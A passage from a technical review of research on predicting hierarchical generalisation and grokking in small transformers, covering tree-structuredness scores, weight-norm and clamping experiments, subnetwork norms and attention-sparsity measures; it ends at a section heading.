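*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the score. The score relies on a property of networks that combine words along a tree. Such a network builds its representation of "red apples" from those two words alone before combining it with the rest of the sentence, so the representation is the same in every sentence. A transformer can mix in information from other words, but it may learn to keep phrases nearly separate.

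The method measures this separation as follows:

1. Run the transformer on the whole sentence. For each span, meaning a run of neighbouring words, add up the final-layer vectors of its words.
2. Run it again with a mask that stops the words in the span from attending to anything outside, and add up their vectors again.
3. Compute the cosine distance between the two sums, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. A distance of zero means that the surrounding words have no effect on the direction of the span's vector.
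4. Build a tree from the top down. Try every way to cut the sentence in two, add the distances of the two parts, and keep the cut with the smallest total. Then do the same inside each part until only single words remain.
5. At each cut, also pick a cut at random and subtract the best total from the random one. Add up these differences over the tree, then average over sentences.

In symbols, the score is

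$$t_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S \in D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathrm{SCI}(S,T)\big] - \mathrm{SCI}\big(S,\hat{T}(S)\big)\Big)$$

where $D$ is the set of sentences, $\mathrm{SCI}(S,T)$ is the sum of the distances over all the spans in tree $T$, and $\hat{T}(S)$ is the tree that the method finds. The expectation is over random trees, and the random cuts in step 5 serve as a cheap estimate of it.

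As an illustration with invented distances, here are the possible first cuts of "red apples are delicious":

| Cut | Left part | Right part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red / apples are delicious | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| red apples / are delicious | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| red apples are / delicious | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The method keeps the middle cut. The total for a random cut averages 0.47, so this step adds about 0.32 to the score. The remaining parts have two words each, so each allows only one cut and adds nothing.

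The subtraction is needed because a network that ignored context completely would have a distance of zero for every span, so it would fit every tree perfectly without fitting any one better than the others. The subtraction gives such a network a score of zero.

Murty and colleagues prove that the best tree-structured approximation has an error no greater than the sum of distances over the chosen trees, so they do not need to train a tree-structured network for comparison. They also checked that the trees reflect how words influence one another. Adding noise to a word usually changed the vectors of words in the same phrase more than those of equally distant words outside it. This held for six of eight networks. When the phrases came from random trees, there was little difference between the effects inside and outside the phrase.

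The method masks attention, but the tree is not derived from the attention pattern. A transformer can compute in a tree-like way even when its attention looks nothing like a tree. Tree-structuredness therefore describes what the network does with information rather than how widely it gathers it, which is all that attention sparsity describes.

In the 2023 experiments, tree-structuredness was highest at the depth where networks generalised best. Unlike norm and sparsity, it reproduced the inverted-U relationship between depth and generalisation.

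### The correct tree with a poor fit

The method can also test whether a network has found the correct grammatical structure. An F1 score compares the brackets in the network's tree with those in the correct parse tree. It combines the share of the network's brackets that are correct with the share of correct brackets that its tree includes.

This comparison did not distinguish the networks that generalised hierarchically from those that never did, because Murty and colleagues found trees close to the correct ones in all of them. One reason is that the method always returns a tree, even if that tree fits hardly better than the alternatives. If the totals in the example were 0.17, 0.15 and 0.16, the method would still cut after "red apples," but the contribution to the score would fall from 0.32 to 0.01. The correct tree would then describe the network's computation only slightly better than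 a wrong one.

A mechanical rule that always splits off the first word can also produce trees that match the correct parse of English sentences fairly well. In the 2022 paper, Murty and colleagues compared their trees with the trees from this rule on three data sets: COGS, which pairs artificial English sentences with logical formulas; M-PCFGSET, which contains nested operations on lists; and GeoQuery, which contains questions about US geography.

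| Agreement with correct parses | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees from the transformer | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Always split off the first word | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random trees | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

The transformer's trees were clearly better than random ones on the first two data sets, but they barely matched the mechanical rule on COGS and did worse than it on the others. The correct parses also helped their scores somewhat, because the mask can start after the first layer, and Murty and colleagues chose the starting layer whose trees agreed best with those parses.

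### From choosing a depth to judging one network

The abstract of the 2023 paper claims only that the score can identify the optimal depth for structural grokking, which is less than an evaluator needs. The paper compared only a few depths, and if there were three, an unrelated quantity would have a one-in-three chance of peaking at the best one. Also, anyone who has trained ten networks at each depth and tested them on out-of-distribution data already knows which depth is best without the score.

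Some networks of the same depth generalise hierarchically and others do not, depending on the random seed. To predict how a single network will generalise, the score would have to distinguish between these networks. Murty and colleagues did not show that it does, or that it rises early enough to predict a later shift.

The 2022 paper comes closer to such a test. Murty and colleagues trained a four-layer network from five seeds on COGS and GeoQuery, and saved it at regular intervals. Across these checkpoints, tree-structuredness correlated more strongly with accuracy on new combinations of familiar words than in-distribution accuracy did. They left out M-PCFGSET because in-distribution accuracy already predicted generalisation perfectly on that data set.

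They suggest that, among checkpoints with similar in-distribution accuracy, a developer should choose the one with the highest score. But their correlation pools checkpoints from throughout training. On COGS, both the score and the accuracy rise over time, which produces a correlation even if the score does not predict which of two fully trained networks is more accurate. A direct test would compare only networks with equal in-distribution accuracy.

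Success rates at a given depth also vary between studies. On tense inflection with four layers, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an average OOD accuracy of about 76% over five seeds. *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2024) reports an average of 47.2% over four seeds for four-layer language models trained for 500,000 steps. The best of these seeds reached 71.1%, so none would have passed the 80% mark at the end of training.

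Ten seeds per depth is reasonable for such small networks, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. If two depths were equally good, a gap as large as seven successes against four would still occur about 37% of the time. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) illustrates the risk of using fewer seeds. Three explanations of when a tiny network groks, including an effect of the number of processor threads, had been based on single runs. When the experiments were repeated with proper controls, all three apparent effects turned out to come from the choice of random seed.

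The best depth also depends on the task and the range of depths tested. Li and colleagues say their bracket classifiers mirror the inverted U, but they compared only one, two and three layers. Two layers favoured the nesting rule most.

Nandi and colleagues overstate the findings on tree-structuredness when they cite the 2022 and 2023 papers as evidence that "pre-trained transformers" behave like tree-structured models on certain tasks. The networks in the 2023 paper learned small tasks from scratch, without pretraining on general text, and the sentences in the two English tasks came from simple artificial grammars. In the 2022 paper, when the networks learned to fill in masked words instead of producing a target output, their trees did not move closer to the correct parses.

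Nandi and colleagues provide another kind of useful evidence, because they change tree-structuredness instead of only measuring it. During training, they add a penalty that pushes the representation of each phrase to be independent of the surrounding words. They apply the penalty to two of the eight attention heads in one layer and use an automatic parser to identify the phrases.

| OOD accuracy, average of four seeds | Without penalty | With penalty |
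|---|---|---|
| Tense inflection | 47.2% | 90.4% |
| Question formation | 42.1% | 99.6% |

On question formation, accuracy settled after an average of 43,000 steps with the penalty and 460,000 without it. This suggests that tree-like computation helps produce the hierarchical rule. The result is weaker evidence that the score can predict generalisation, because the penalty also gives the network information about the correct parses of its training sentences. A network that becomes tree-like without this information may use a different tree.

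### Training data can decide the rule

Qin and colleagues fixed the depth at six layers for question formation and four for tense inflection, and changed the training data. Their main finding concerns centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." In right-branching sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait," the extra clause comes at the end.

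Qin and colleagues trained networks to form questions and, as a side task, to copy statements. When they removed centre-embedded sentences from the copied statements, none of the networks trained from 50 different seeds learned the hierarchical rule for question formation. When every copied statement was centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

They explain the effect by what the network must do to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the verb usually comes just after its subject, so nearby words are enough. A centre-embedded clause puts a varying number of words, including another verb, between the two. The network must then track which verb belongs to which subject, which it can do efficiently by representing the sentence's structure.

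Small changes to the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones sharply reduced the typical OOD accuracy. Networks trained on 99% right-branching statements consistently moved the first auxiliary and scored 0%. Removing the remaining 1% of centre-embedded statements raised the score to about 25%, the level of random guessing, so the networks no longer followed either rule.

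The variety of sentence structures mattered as well. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements but varied how many different syntax trees the statements had:

- With fewer than five trees, training was stable, but the networks memorised. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures like those they had seen and guessed on the rest.
- With about 5 to 20 trees, OOD accuracy swung up and down during training.
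- With at least 50 trees, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

The size of the swings is the average change, up or down, in OOD accuracy between measurements taken every 2,000 steps. A run that goes from 0% to 80%, then 20%, then 90% has changes of 80, 60 and 70 points, for an average of 70. Runs with larger swings applied either rule less consistently at the end of training.

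This instability affects how to read the inverted U, because a run that passes 80% and later falls back to 20% still counts as a success by that criterion. On the original question-formation data, every run that Qin and colleagues plotted first fell to 0% on the OOD questions, and many then swung widely for the rest of training. An indicator measured at one checkpoint would have to track these swings to predict which rule the model is using at that point.

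The data experiments also set a harder baseline for any internal indicator to beat. The absence of centre-embedded sentences from the training data is already enough to predict that a network of this kind will not learn the hierarchical rule for questions. A norm or a tree score would have to predict something the data cannot, such as how each of the 50 seeds trained on the same unstable mixture will generalise.

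### The training objective and the simplest grammar

The same network can also learn different rules from the same sentences if it has to predict different parts of them. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including question formation in English and German. Language modelling trains the network to predict every word of the statement and the question. Other objectives train it to predict only the question, fill in missing auxiliaries, or pick the right auxiliary from a list.

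Nearly all the networks reached close to 100% in-distribution accuracy, but only language modelling gave high OOD accuracy on all five tasks. For English question formation, Ahuja and colleagues also tested the other objectives with different widths, numbers of heads and depths (from 2 to 16 layers). The best of these settings averaged 60% OOD accuracy, compared with 76% for language modelling. That setting used 12 layers and the objective most similar to language modelling, in which the network reads the statement from left to right but learns to predict only the question.

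This helps explain why earlier studies, which used other training objectives, found that transformers generalise by word order. It also fits the findings about training data, because a network that is never trained to predict the statement gets less training in linking subjects to verbs across a centre-embedded clause.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language models prefer the hierarchical rule when it is part of the simplest good explanation of all the sentences. To test this, they wrote a hierarchical grammar and a word-order grammar for a simplified agreement task, and scored each by its posterior probability given the training data. This probability is higher for shorter grammars and for grammars that make the data more likely.

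On a data set with 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar fitted slightly worse than the word-order grammar, with a log-likelihood of −639 against −616. But it needed far fewer rules, so its log prior was −367 against −619. The two sum to −1,006 for the hierarchical grammar and −1,235 for the word-order grammar, so the hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior. With only 12 types of sentence, a crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other had a higher posterior than both. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically on the data sets where the hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior.

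This forecast uses the training data but no measurements of the network. Qin and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule late or why results differ between seeds. A posterior computed from the data is the same for every seed, so it cannot distinguish between networks trained on the same sentences.

### Two rules inside one network

Norm, sparsity and tree-structuredness each give one value for a whole network, but a network may contain parts that implement different rules. Ahuja and colleagues looked for such parts by switching off attention heads without changing any weights. They searched a question-formation network, trained for 15,000 steps and with an OOD accuracy of 30%, for sets of heads that behaved differently.

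One set of attention heads scored 100% on the out-of-distribution questions, while another scored 0% on them and 100% in-distribution, exactly as the first-auxiliary rule would. The same search on untrained networks never did better than guessing, so the search alone had not created the rules. Both sets of heads persisted through the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

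The search used OOD examples with their correct answers, so it cannot predict generalisation from in-distribution data alone. It also shows only that each rule is available somewhere in the network, not how the full network combines the rules. Still, it suggests why whole-network measures may fail to predict generalisation. If two groups of heads push the output in opposite directions, a small change in their relative influence could reverse the output while barely changing the total norm or mean entropy.

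The account does not cover models with a single head per layer. On average, the search found neither rule in them, although they generalised somewhat better than models with four heads, at about 70% against 60%. In the larger models, the competition depended on the training data. When Ahuja and colleagues added examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule, the models no longer had a working set of heads for the first-auxiliary rule.

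## Experiments that track or fix the weight norm during grokking

The weight norm did not predict which rule Murty and colleagues' networks would follow. The reason to expect it might came largely from research on grokking, a late jump in held-out accuracy during training. Liu and colleagues attributed this jump to the norm, arguing that networks generalise when the norm lies in a moderate range and that weight decay slowly brings it there. Later researchers tested this explanation by making networks grok while the norm rose, by comparing networks with equal norms, and by holding the norm at a chosen value during training.

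### The case for a moderate norm

Liu and colleagues first measured how well a network can do at different weight norms. For each norm, they trained the network until the loss settled, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant, and recorded the loss on training and held-out data. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain value, giving an L-shaped curve. Held-out loss was lowest near that value and higher on both sides, giving a U-shaped curve. They call the region of low held-out loss the "Goldilocks" zone.

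At large norms the two curves disagree, because a network there can fit its training data and still fail on held-out data. If training starts in this region, the network soon fits its examples, and after that the training loss barely moves the weights. Weight decay keeps shrinking them, and the norm reaches the favourable value $w_c$ after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

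where $w_0$ is again the starting norm and $\gamma$ the strength of the decay. If the decay is ten times weaker, the wait is ten times as long.

In one experiment, a small network learned to imitate another network of the same design. When its initial weights were twice the usual size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay, and generalised sooner with strong decay. The time to reach 95% accuracy on the training data did not depend on the decay, while the time to reach 95% on the test data was inversely proportional to it. Networks that started with weights at half the usual size generalised quickly at every decay setting.

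Liu and colleagues also produced grokking in one task and removed it in another. Networks trained to recognise handwritten digits do not normally grok, but they did when the researchers cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the weight norm ordinarily rose while the network memorised, then fell below its starting value as it generalised. When the researchers started the transformer at 0.8 times the usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose almost together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still reports that controlling the initial norm can induce or eliminate grokking.

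The account fits less well with one of their own results, in which a network that predicted a property of molecules grokked without weight decay. They attribute this to implicit regularisation, a tendency of training itself to favour some solutions over others. They describe the U shape as common in practice but don't claim that it is universal.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, repeated the handwritten-digit experiment with one change, which was to subtract a small multiple of the squared norm from the loss:

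$$L' = L - \delta \sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \delta = 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

Training then favours larger weights. In the unmodified run, the norm was roughly 40 to 80 and fell as the network generalised. In the modified run, it kept rising, in the range of 100 to 400, and the network still generalised late.

This is a limited counterexample to the idea that a network has to enter one particular band of norms. Golechha found $\delta$ by manual search, kept a weight decay of 0.01, and showed a rising norm only for the digits. In a second experiment, on film reviews, the norm fell as usual. Golechha's conclusion that the norm does not cause grokking goes further than the evidence. Even if no particular norm is necessary, the norm could affect how long grokking takes.

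Golechha proposes three other quantities to track. One is absolute weight entropy, the sum of $-|w|\log|w|$ over the weights of a layer. It fell sharply as the network generalised, whether the norm was falling or rising. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the entropy, so it has the same rescaling problem as the norm.

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaced weight decay with either an L1 or a nuclear-norm penalty. The L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, favours solutions in which many weights are zero. The nuclear-norm penalty, on the sum of a weight matrix's singular values, favours matrices of low rank. A small network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked under either penalty, as it did under weight decay, and the delay was longer when the penalty was weaker. Under the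 L1 penalty, the network generalised even though the L2 norm of its weights increased after it had memorised the training examples.

Their theorem gives a reason why different penalties have similar effects. Under certain conditions on the loss near the starting weights, training has two stages. The network first fits the data while its weights stay close to their starting values. The penalty then moves the weights towards the solution it favours among those that fit the data. This second stage takes a number of steps proportional to $1/(\alpha\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The network ends up generalising only if that solution generalises.

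An L2 penalty can favour a bad solution. Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the correct weights are (0, 1). The only training example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 2, so any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$ fit it.

| Weights that fit the example | L2 norm | Sum of absolute values | Answer for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), correct | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

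The second row has the smallest L2 norm of all the solutions that fit, but it is wrong. An L1 penalty would pick the first row.

Notsawo and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. In one task, a model had to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, it fitted the measurements early and found the correct numbers much later. On tasks of this kind, when the model started with large weights and was trained with weight decay alone, its test error changed abruptly as the norm changed, but it settled on a wrong answer. A shrinking norm and a sudden change in test error can therefore resemble grokking even when the model never generalises.

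*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports that transformers trained without weight decay generalised on modular addition and subtraction while their weight norm rose continuously. These transformers were "students" trained on arithmetic modulo 107, using both the correct answers and the output probabilities of a "teacher" that had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113. The students generalised from as little as 20% of the possible input pairs. Without a teacher or weight decay, a transformer trained on 30% of the pairs did not grok within 15,000 iterations.

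The students are good evidence that a solution with a large norm can generalise. They provide little evidence about whether a network would find one on its own, because their teacher had already learned modular arithmetic. Singh and colleagues also found that the students generalised better with weight decay.

### Equal norms and different delays

If the norm determined when a network generalises, two networks with equal norms should generalise at about the same time. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, compared such networks on addition modulo 67. They trained a network until it generalised, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and retrained it. The pruned network generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data.

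The reduced network also started with a smaller norm, which might have explained why it generalised earlier. Minegishi and colleagues therefore scaled down the initial weights of a full network until the two norms were equal. The full network still generalised much later. However, the norms were equal only at the start of training, and the researchers had used a network that had already found the solution to choose which weights to keep in the reduced one. The experiment shows that a small initial norm is not enough for early generalisation, but not how the norm during training affects the delay.

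Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, compared two sets of training runs with the same weight norm at every step. In the ordinary runs, transformers learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the table and took 14,360 steps on average to generalise. In the second set, they blended 10% of another example's activations into each example's just before the output layer, and rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same course as in the ordinary runs. Of these 30 networks, 28 grokked within 50,000 steps, taking 22,664 steps on average, over 8,000 more than in the ordinary runs despite the matched norm.

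They attribute the difference to spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the variation in a network's activations is spread across directions. Spectral entropy normally falls before grokking, and the blending keeps it high. But blending also corrupts the information that reaches the output layer, which could slow learning in other ways. Spectral entropy also fell in simple feed-forward networks that never grokked, so a fall does not guarantee generalisation.

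The ordinary runs are a more direct test of the norm as an indicator. Truong and colleagues tried to predict how many steps remained before each network would grok. The norm explained 7% of the variation, while how far the spectral entropy was from its typical value at grokking explained 51%. The norm rose and then levelled off, even though weight decay was on. Checkpoints with high test accuracy had high norms, but other checkpoints with almost the same norms had much lower test accuracy.

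### Holding the norm at a chosen value

Several of the same researchers then changed the norm directly. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained mainly small feed-forward networks without layer normalisation on modular addition. They first let the networks train freely and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%.

For addition modulo 59, this norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the table. For a given table and weight decay, it varied by 1–2% across training sets of different sizes. At a stronger weight decay, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to grok sevenfold but left the norm at about 49.

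The value varies with the weight decay and the modulus. It was about 49, 55 and 63 when the weight decay was 3, 1 and 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus went from 29 to 97. An investigator could use it as a threshold only after watching similar networks grok with the same weight decay and modulus.

To test whether networks need to reach this norm, Truong and colleagues let them memorise the training data and then held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling all the weights after every step. Each comparison used the same initial weights and data split. The networks grokked at every norm in the table below, but at very different times.

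| Held norm | Relative to free training | Median steps to grok | Same, with learning rate 8 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The delay approximately follows

$$T \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the held norm divided by the norm at which a freely trained network groks. Increasing $\rho$ by 0.1 multiplies the wait by $e^{0.75} \approx 2.1$. Sixteen networks at each of ten norms confirmed the pattern for $\rho$ from 0.85 to 1.25. At 1.30 the wait was shorter than the formula predicts. Four sizes of table gave similar exponents, from 7.1 to 7.9. For a smaller table, modulo 31, networks held at 0.85 did not grok within the time allowed, so the norm can also be too low.

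These results are compatible with much of the earlier counter-evidence. Networks can grok at high norms because no single norm is necessary, as both Golechha and Notsawo and colleagues had found. An experiment that ends too early can miss this. At the lower learning rate in the table, no network held at 1.30 grokked before step 20,000. Truong and colleagues had concluded from an earlier, shorter experiment that a high norm prevents grokking.

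The weight norm's effect on grokking time depends on holding the norm fixed. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm, then let training continue freely, the median time to grok stayed within about 15% of normal. Holding the norm fixed at values in a narrower range, from 0.90 to 1.15 times the usual norm, changed the time by a factor of 7.3. A one-off change has little effect because it soon disappears. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, so decay alone would remove a 30% excess in about 260 steps.

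This also explains why the delay can grow so much faster than Liu and colleagues' formula predicts. Their account assumes the norm can fall, so doubling the starting norm adds only a fixed time of $0.69/\gamma$. The clamping experiment holds the norm fixed, so the network has to reach a solution that generalises at that norm.

Truong and colleagues make two claims that are stronger than their data. They say the learning rate has about a twofold effect, but their table shows a factor of 3.2 at the usual norm. The norm still had the larger effect, about 19-fold at the lower learning rate. They also say that no weight decay setting reaches the slow states at norms of 63 to 71, but they support this with runs at decays of 1 and above, and they report elsewhere that networks with a decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63. At low norms, they accept that the faster grokking may be no different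 from the effect of stronger decay.

The norm can have a large effect in this experiment and still be a poor predictor in ordinary use. The clamp forces networks to have different norms. Without the clamp, networks in the same setup grok at almost the same norm, so their norms at that point cannot explain why some took much longer than others. The norm at grokking differs between setups, but largely because of the weight decay and the task, which the developer already knows.

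### Layer normalisation and a second task

Layer normalisation weakens the link between the norm and the delay, because it can cancel the scale of the weights before it. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training sets of different sizes. Only the norm of the unembedding, the last matrix, which turns activations into scores for each possible answer, stayed within 3–5%. Nothing rescales its output, so its size still affects the answers. Holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the delay by at most about a factor of two.

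When Truong and colleagues removed layer normalisation from the transformer, the effect of the total norm returned and was stronger than in the feed-forward networks. The median time to grok was 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 6,608 at the usual norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times. The exponent was about 15, so a rise of 0.1 in the relative norm made grokking take almost five times as long. This dependence on layer normalisation may explain why, in a separate experiment, clipping the norm of a transformer with layer normalisation did not change how its attention heads specialised.

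Language models generally use layer normalisation or something similar, so their total weight norm is unlikely to predict generalisation as it does in these small networks. The norm of the final matrix is a more plausible predictor, but the evidence for it comes from one-layer models that learned arithmetic.

The second task was sparse parity, in which each input is a list of +1s and −1s and the answer is the product of the numbers at a few hidden positions. The norm at grokking again depended on weight decay and varied by only about 3% when the learning rate changed fourfold. Unlike in addition, it also shifted with the amount of training data. Holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the weight decay, and no further effect. Truong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sparse parity has good solutions at many different norms, while modular addition has essentially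 one, at a particular scale.

### When a network generalises and which rule it learns

In these experiments the weight norm can affect when a network generalises, but an investigator cannot tell from the norm which rule the network learns. The networks held at norms of 46 and 71 all learned to add numbers they had not seen added before. Someone who knew only the norms could have predicted which networks would take longer, but not that they would learn addition.

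Nearly all of these experiments score networks on held-out data from the same source as the training data, so they could hardly have shown more. The held-out sums come from the same table as the training sums, and the held-out digits from the same collection as the training digits. Singh and colleagues describe their work as a study of distribution shift, and they do change the modulus between teacher and student, but they test each student on the modulus it trained on. Unlike the question-formation task, none of these tests distinguishes between two rules that both fit the training data.

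The results may still matter indirectly for out-of-distribution behaviour. Structural grokking also happens late in training, so a high norm might delay it beyond the end of training. Clamping the weight norm on the question-formation task could test this, provided that the networks had no layer normalisation or that the experimenter clamped the relevant norm.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises work by Varma and colleagues, who explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit here is a set of weights that carries out a computation. The generalising circuit can produce equally strong outputs with a smaller weight norm, so weight decay favours it in the long run. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted, and then observed, that a network can lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on too little data.

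If two rules compete in the same way, weight decay should favour the one that needs smaller weights. To predict which one that is, an investigator would have to know how large the weights must be for each rule, which cannot be worked out from the norm of the finished network. The rule with the smaller weights may also be the wrong one, as with the weights (0.4, 0.8) above.

A network can also follow a partial rule before it groks. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained transformers on addition, and the transformers got some held-out sums right during the long plateau. The share they got right matched the share whose reversed form, $b + a$ instead of $a + b$, was in the training data. This suggests that the transformers had learned that order does not matter well before they learned to add. On division, where order does matter, accuracy on held-out examples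 stayed near zero until the transformers grokked. Generalisation can also disappear much later, as *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes for networks trained without weight decay.

### The norm of a few neurons

The norms of different parts of a network can also change in opposite directions, which the total norm does not show. In the main experiment in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on sparse parity, with three relevant positions out of 40. After training, they removed neurons one at a time, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. In five runs, only six or eight neurons were left.

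They then looked back at how these neurons had developed. For most of training, their average norm was about the same as the other neurons'. Shortly before the network grokked, their average norm began to grow rapidly, while the norms of the other neurons slowly declined. Soon afterwards, the small group alone could reproduce the whole network's predictions.

The total weight norm can barely change while a few neurons take over the computation. In an invented example, 1,000 neurons each have a norm of 1, so the total is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. If six of them grow to 5 and the other 994 shrink to 0.9, the total becomes $\sqrt{6 \times 25 + 994 \times 0.81} \approx 30.9$, a fall of about 2%.

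The norm of the right subnetwork is therefore more informative than the total norm, but Merrill and colleagues could identify that subnetwork only after training had finished. The number of neurons the network needs to keep its predictions is easier to use, since investigators can compute it from the training data at any point. This number dropped by orders of magnitude when held-out accuracy jumped, so investigators can use it to detect generalisation but not to forecast it.

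The number of neurons in the group also gave a clue to how the network computed its answers. Merrill and colleagues show that eight neurons can calculate the parity of three numbers if each responds to one combination, and that a modified version needs only six. There is also a solution with four neurons, but none of their networks learned it. They could make this comparison because they knew the correct rule.

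Minegishi and colleagues also learned more from which weights were large than from the total norm. Their full and reduced networks ended training with similar L2 norms but different sums of absolute values. For example, the weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their absolute values add up to 7 and 5. The set of largest weights changed most between epochs 16,000 and 20,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when test accuracy was rising fastest.

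Another experiment started from a network that had memorised its training examples. The weights stayed fixed, and training only determined which ones to remove. Average test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% after 1,400 epochs with weight decay. Removing weights also lowers the total norm, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of which weights are kept from the effect of their overall size. It does show that a network can come close to full generalisation without adjusting any of the weights it keeps.

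Subnetwork norms might be more useful than the total norm when a network contains two competing rules. Ahuja and colleagues found a set of attention heads for each rule in one such network, trained on question formation. Tracking the norms of the two sets could show which rule was gaining influence, unless layer normalisation cancelled the difference. But the sets would first have to be found without using out-of-distribution answers, which Ahuja and colleagues used to find theirs.

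## Experiments on attention: how concentrated it is and where it points

The total weight norm can stay almost constant while a few important neurons grow. Average attention sparsity can likewise hide changes in individual heads, because it combines heads with different functions. How concentrated attention is also depends on many things besides the rule a network has learned. Researchers have had some success using where attention points to predict which rule small transformers will follow out of distribution, although the heads used for these predictions don't always help carry out the rule.

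### What else makes attention sparser

Training on longer texts is one cause of concentrated attention. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters on texts of different maximum lengths, from 256 to 8,192 tokens. They then measured the share of attention weights that fell below a small threshold on held-out texts. Models trained on longer texts had a larger share of these small weights and lower attention entropy, whatever the length of the held-out texts. The researchers attribute this to the way the models encode position, which lowers the scores of distant tokens, and to dividing attention among more tokens.

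The models' predictions did not improve in step. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Longest training text (tokens) | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 18.51 | 15.71 | 14.77 | 14.51 | 14.52 | 16.30 |

The model with the sparsest attention predicted worse than the one trained on texts of 512 tokens. Muhtar and colleagues suggest that very long texts dampen the variation in activations too much. They also trained models on longer texts for fewer steps to keep total computation equal, which may explain part of the decline. Sparsity can therefore keep rising while prediction gets worse, although the experiment measured prediction by perplexity, which does not show which of two rules a model follows.

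Entropy is also hard to compare between inputs of different lengths, because its maximum rises with the number of tokens a head can attend to, from about 4.6 for 100 tokens to 6.9 for 1,000. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes this problem in comparing models whose heads attend over different parts of the input. It treats entropy only as exploratory evidence, because low entropy doesn't show what a head attends to or imply better performance.

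Attention sinks also make entropy harder to interpret. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention even though it carries little meaning. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first of five tokens and 0.025 to each of the others, its entropy is 0.46, so its attention looks concentrated. But if the first token is left out and the other weights are rescaled to sum to one, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four tokens, because the head attends to all four equally.

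Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much each token contributes to the output of an attention layer. For a single head, the contribution of token $j$ is

$$c_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and $o$ is the head's output. The contributions sum to one, and a token that pulls against the output has a negative one. In one dimension, a token with attention 0.9 and value 0.1 adds 0.09 to the output, while a token with attention 0.1 and value 9 adds 0.9. The second token accounts for 91% of the output with a ninth of the attention.

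One experiment compared measures of token importance by removing the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recording how much the predictions of four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got worse. Attention weights alone were the poorest guide to which tokens mattered, and contribution weights were the best. The comparison excluded attention sinks because deleting them does disproportionate damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the function of sinks is to weaken the layer's output by opposing the other tokens.

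### Sudden learning and particular patterns

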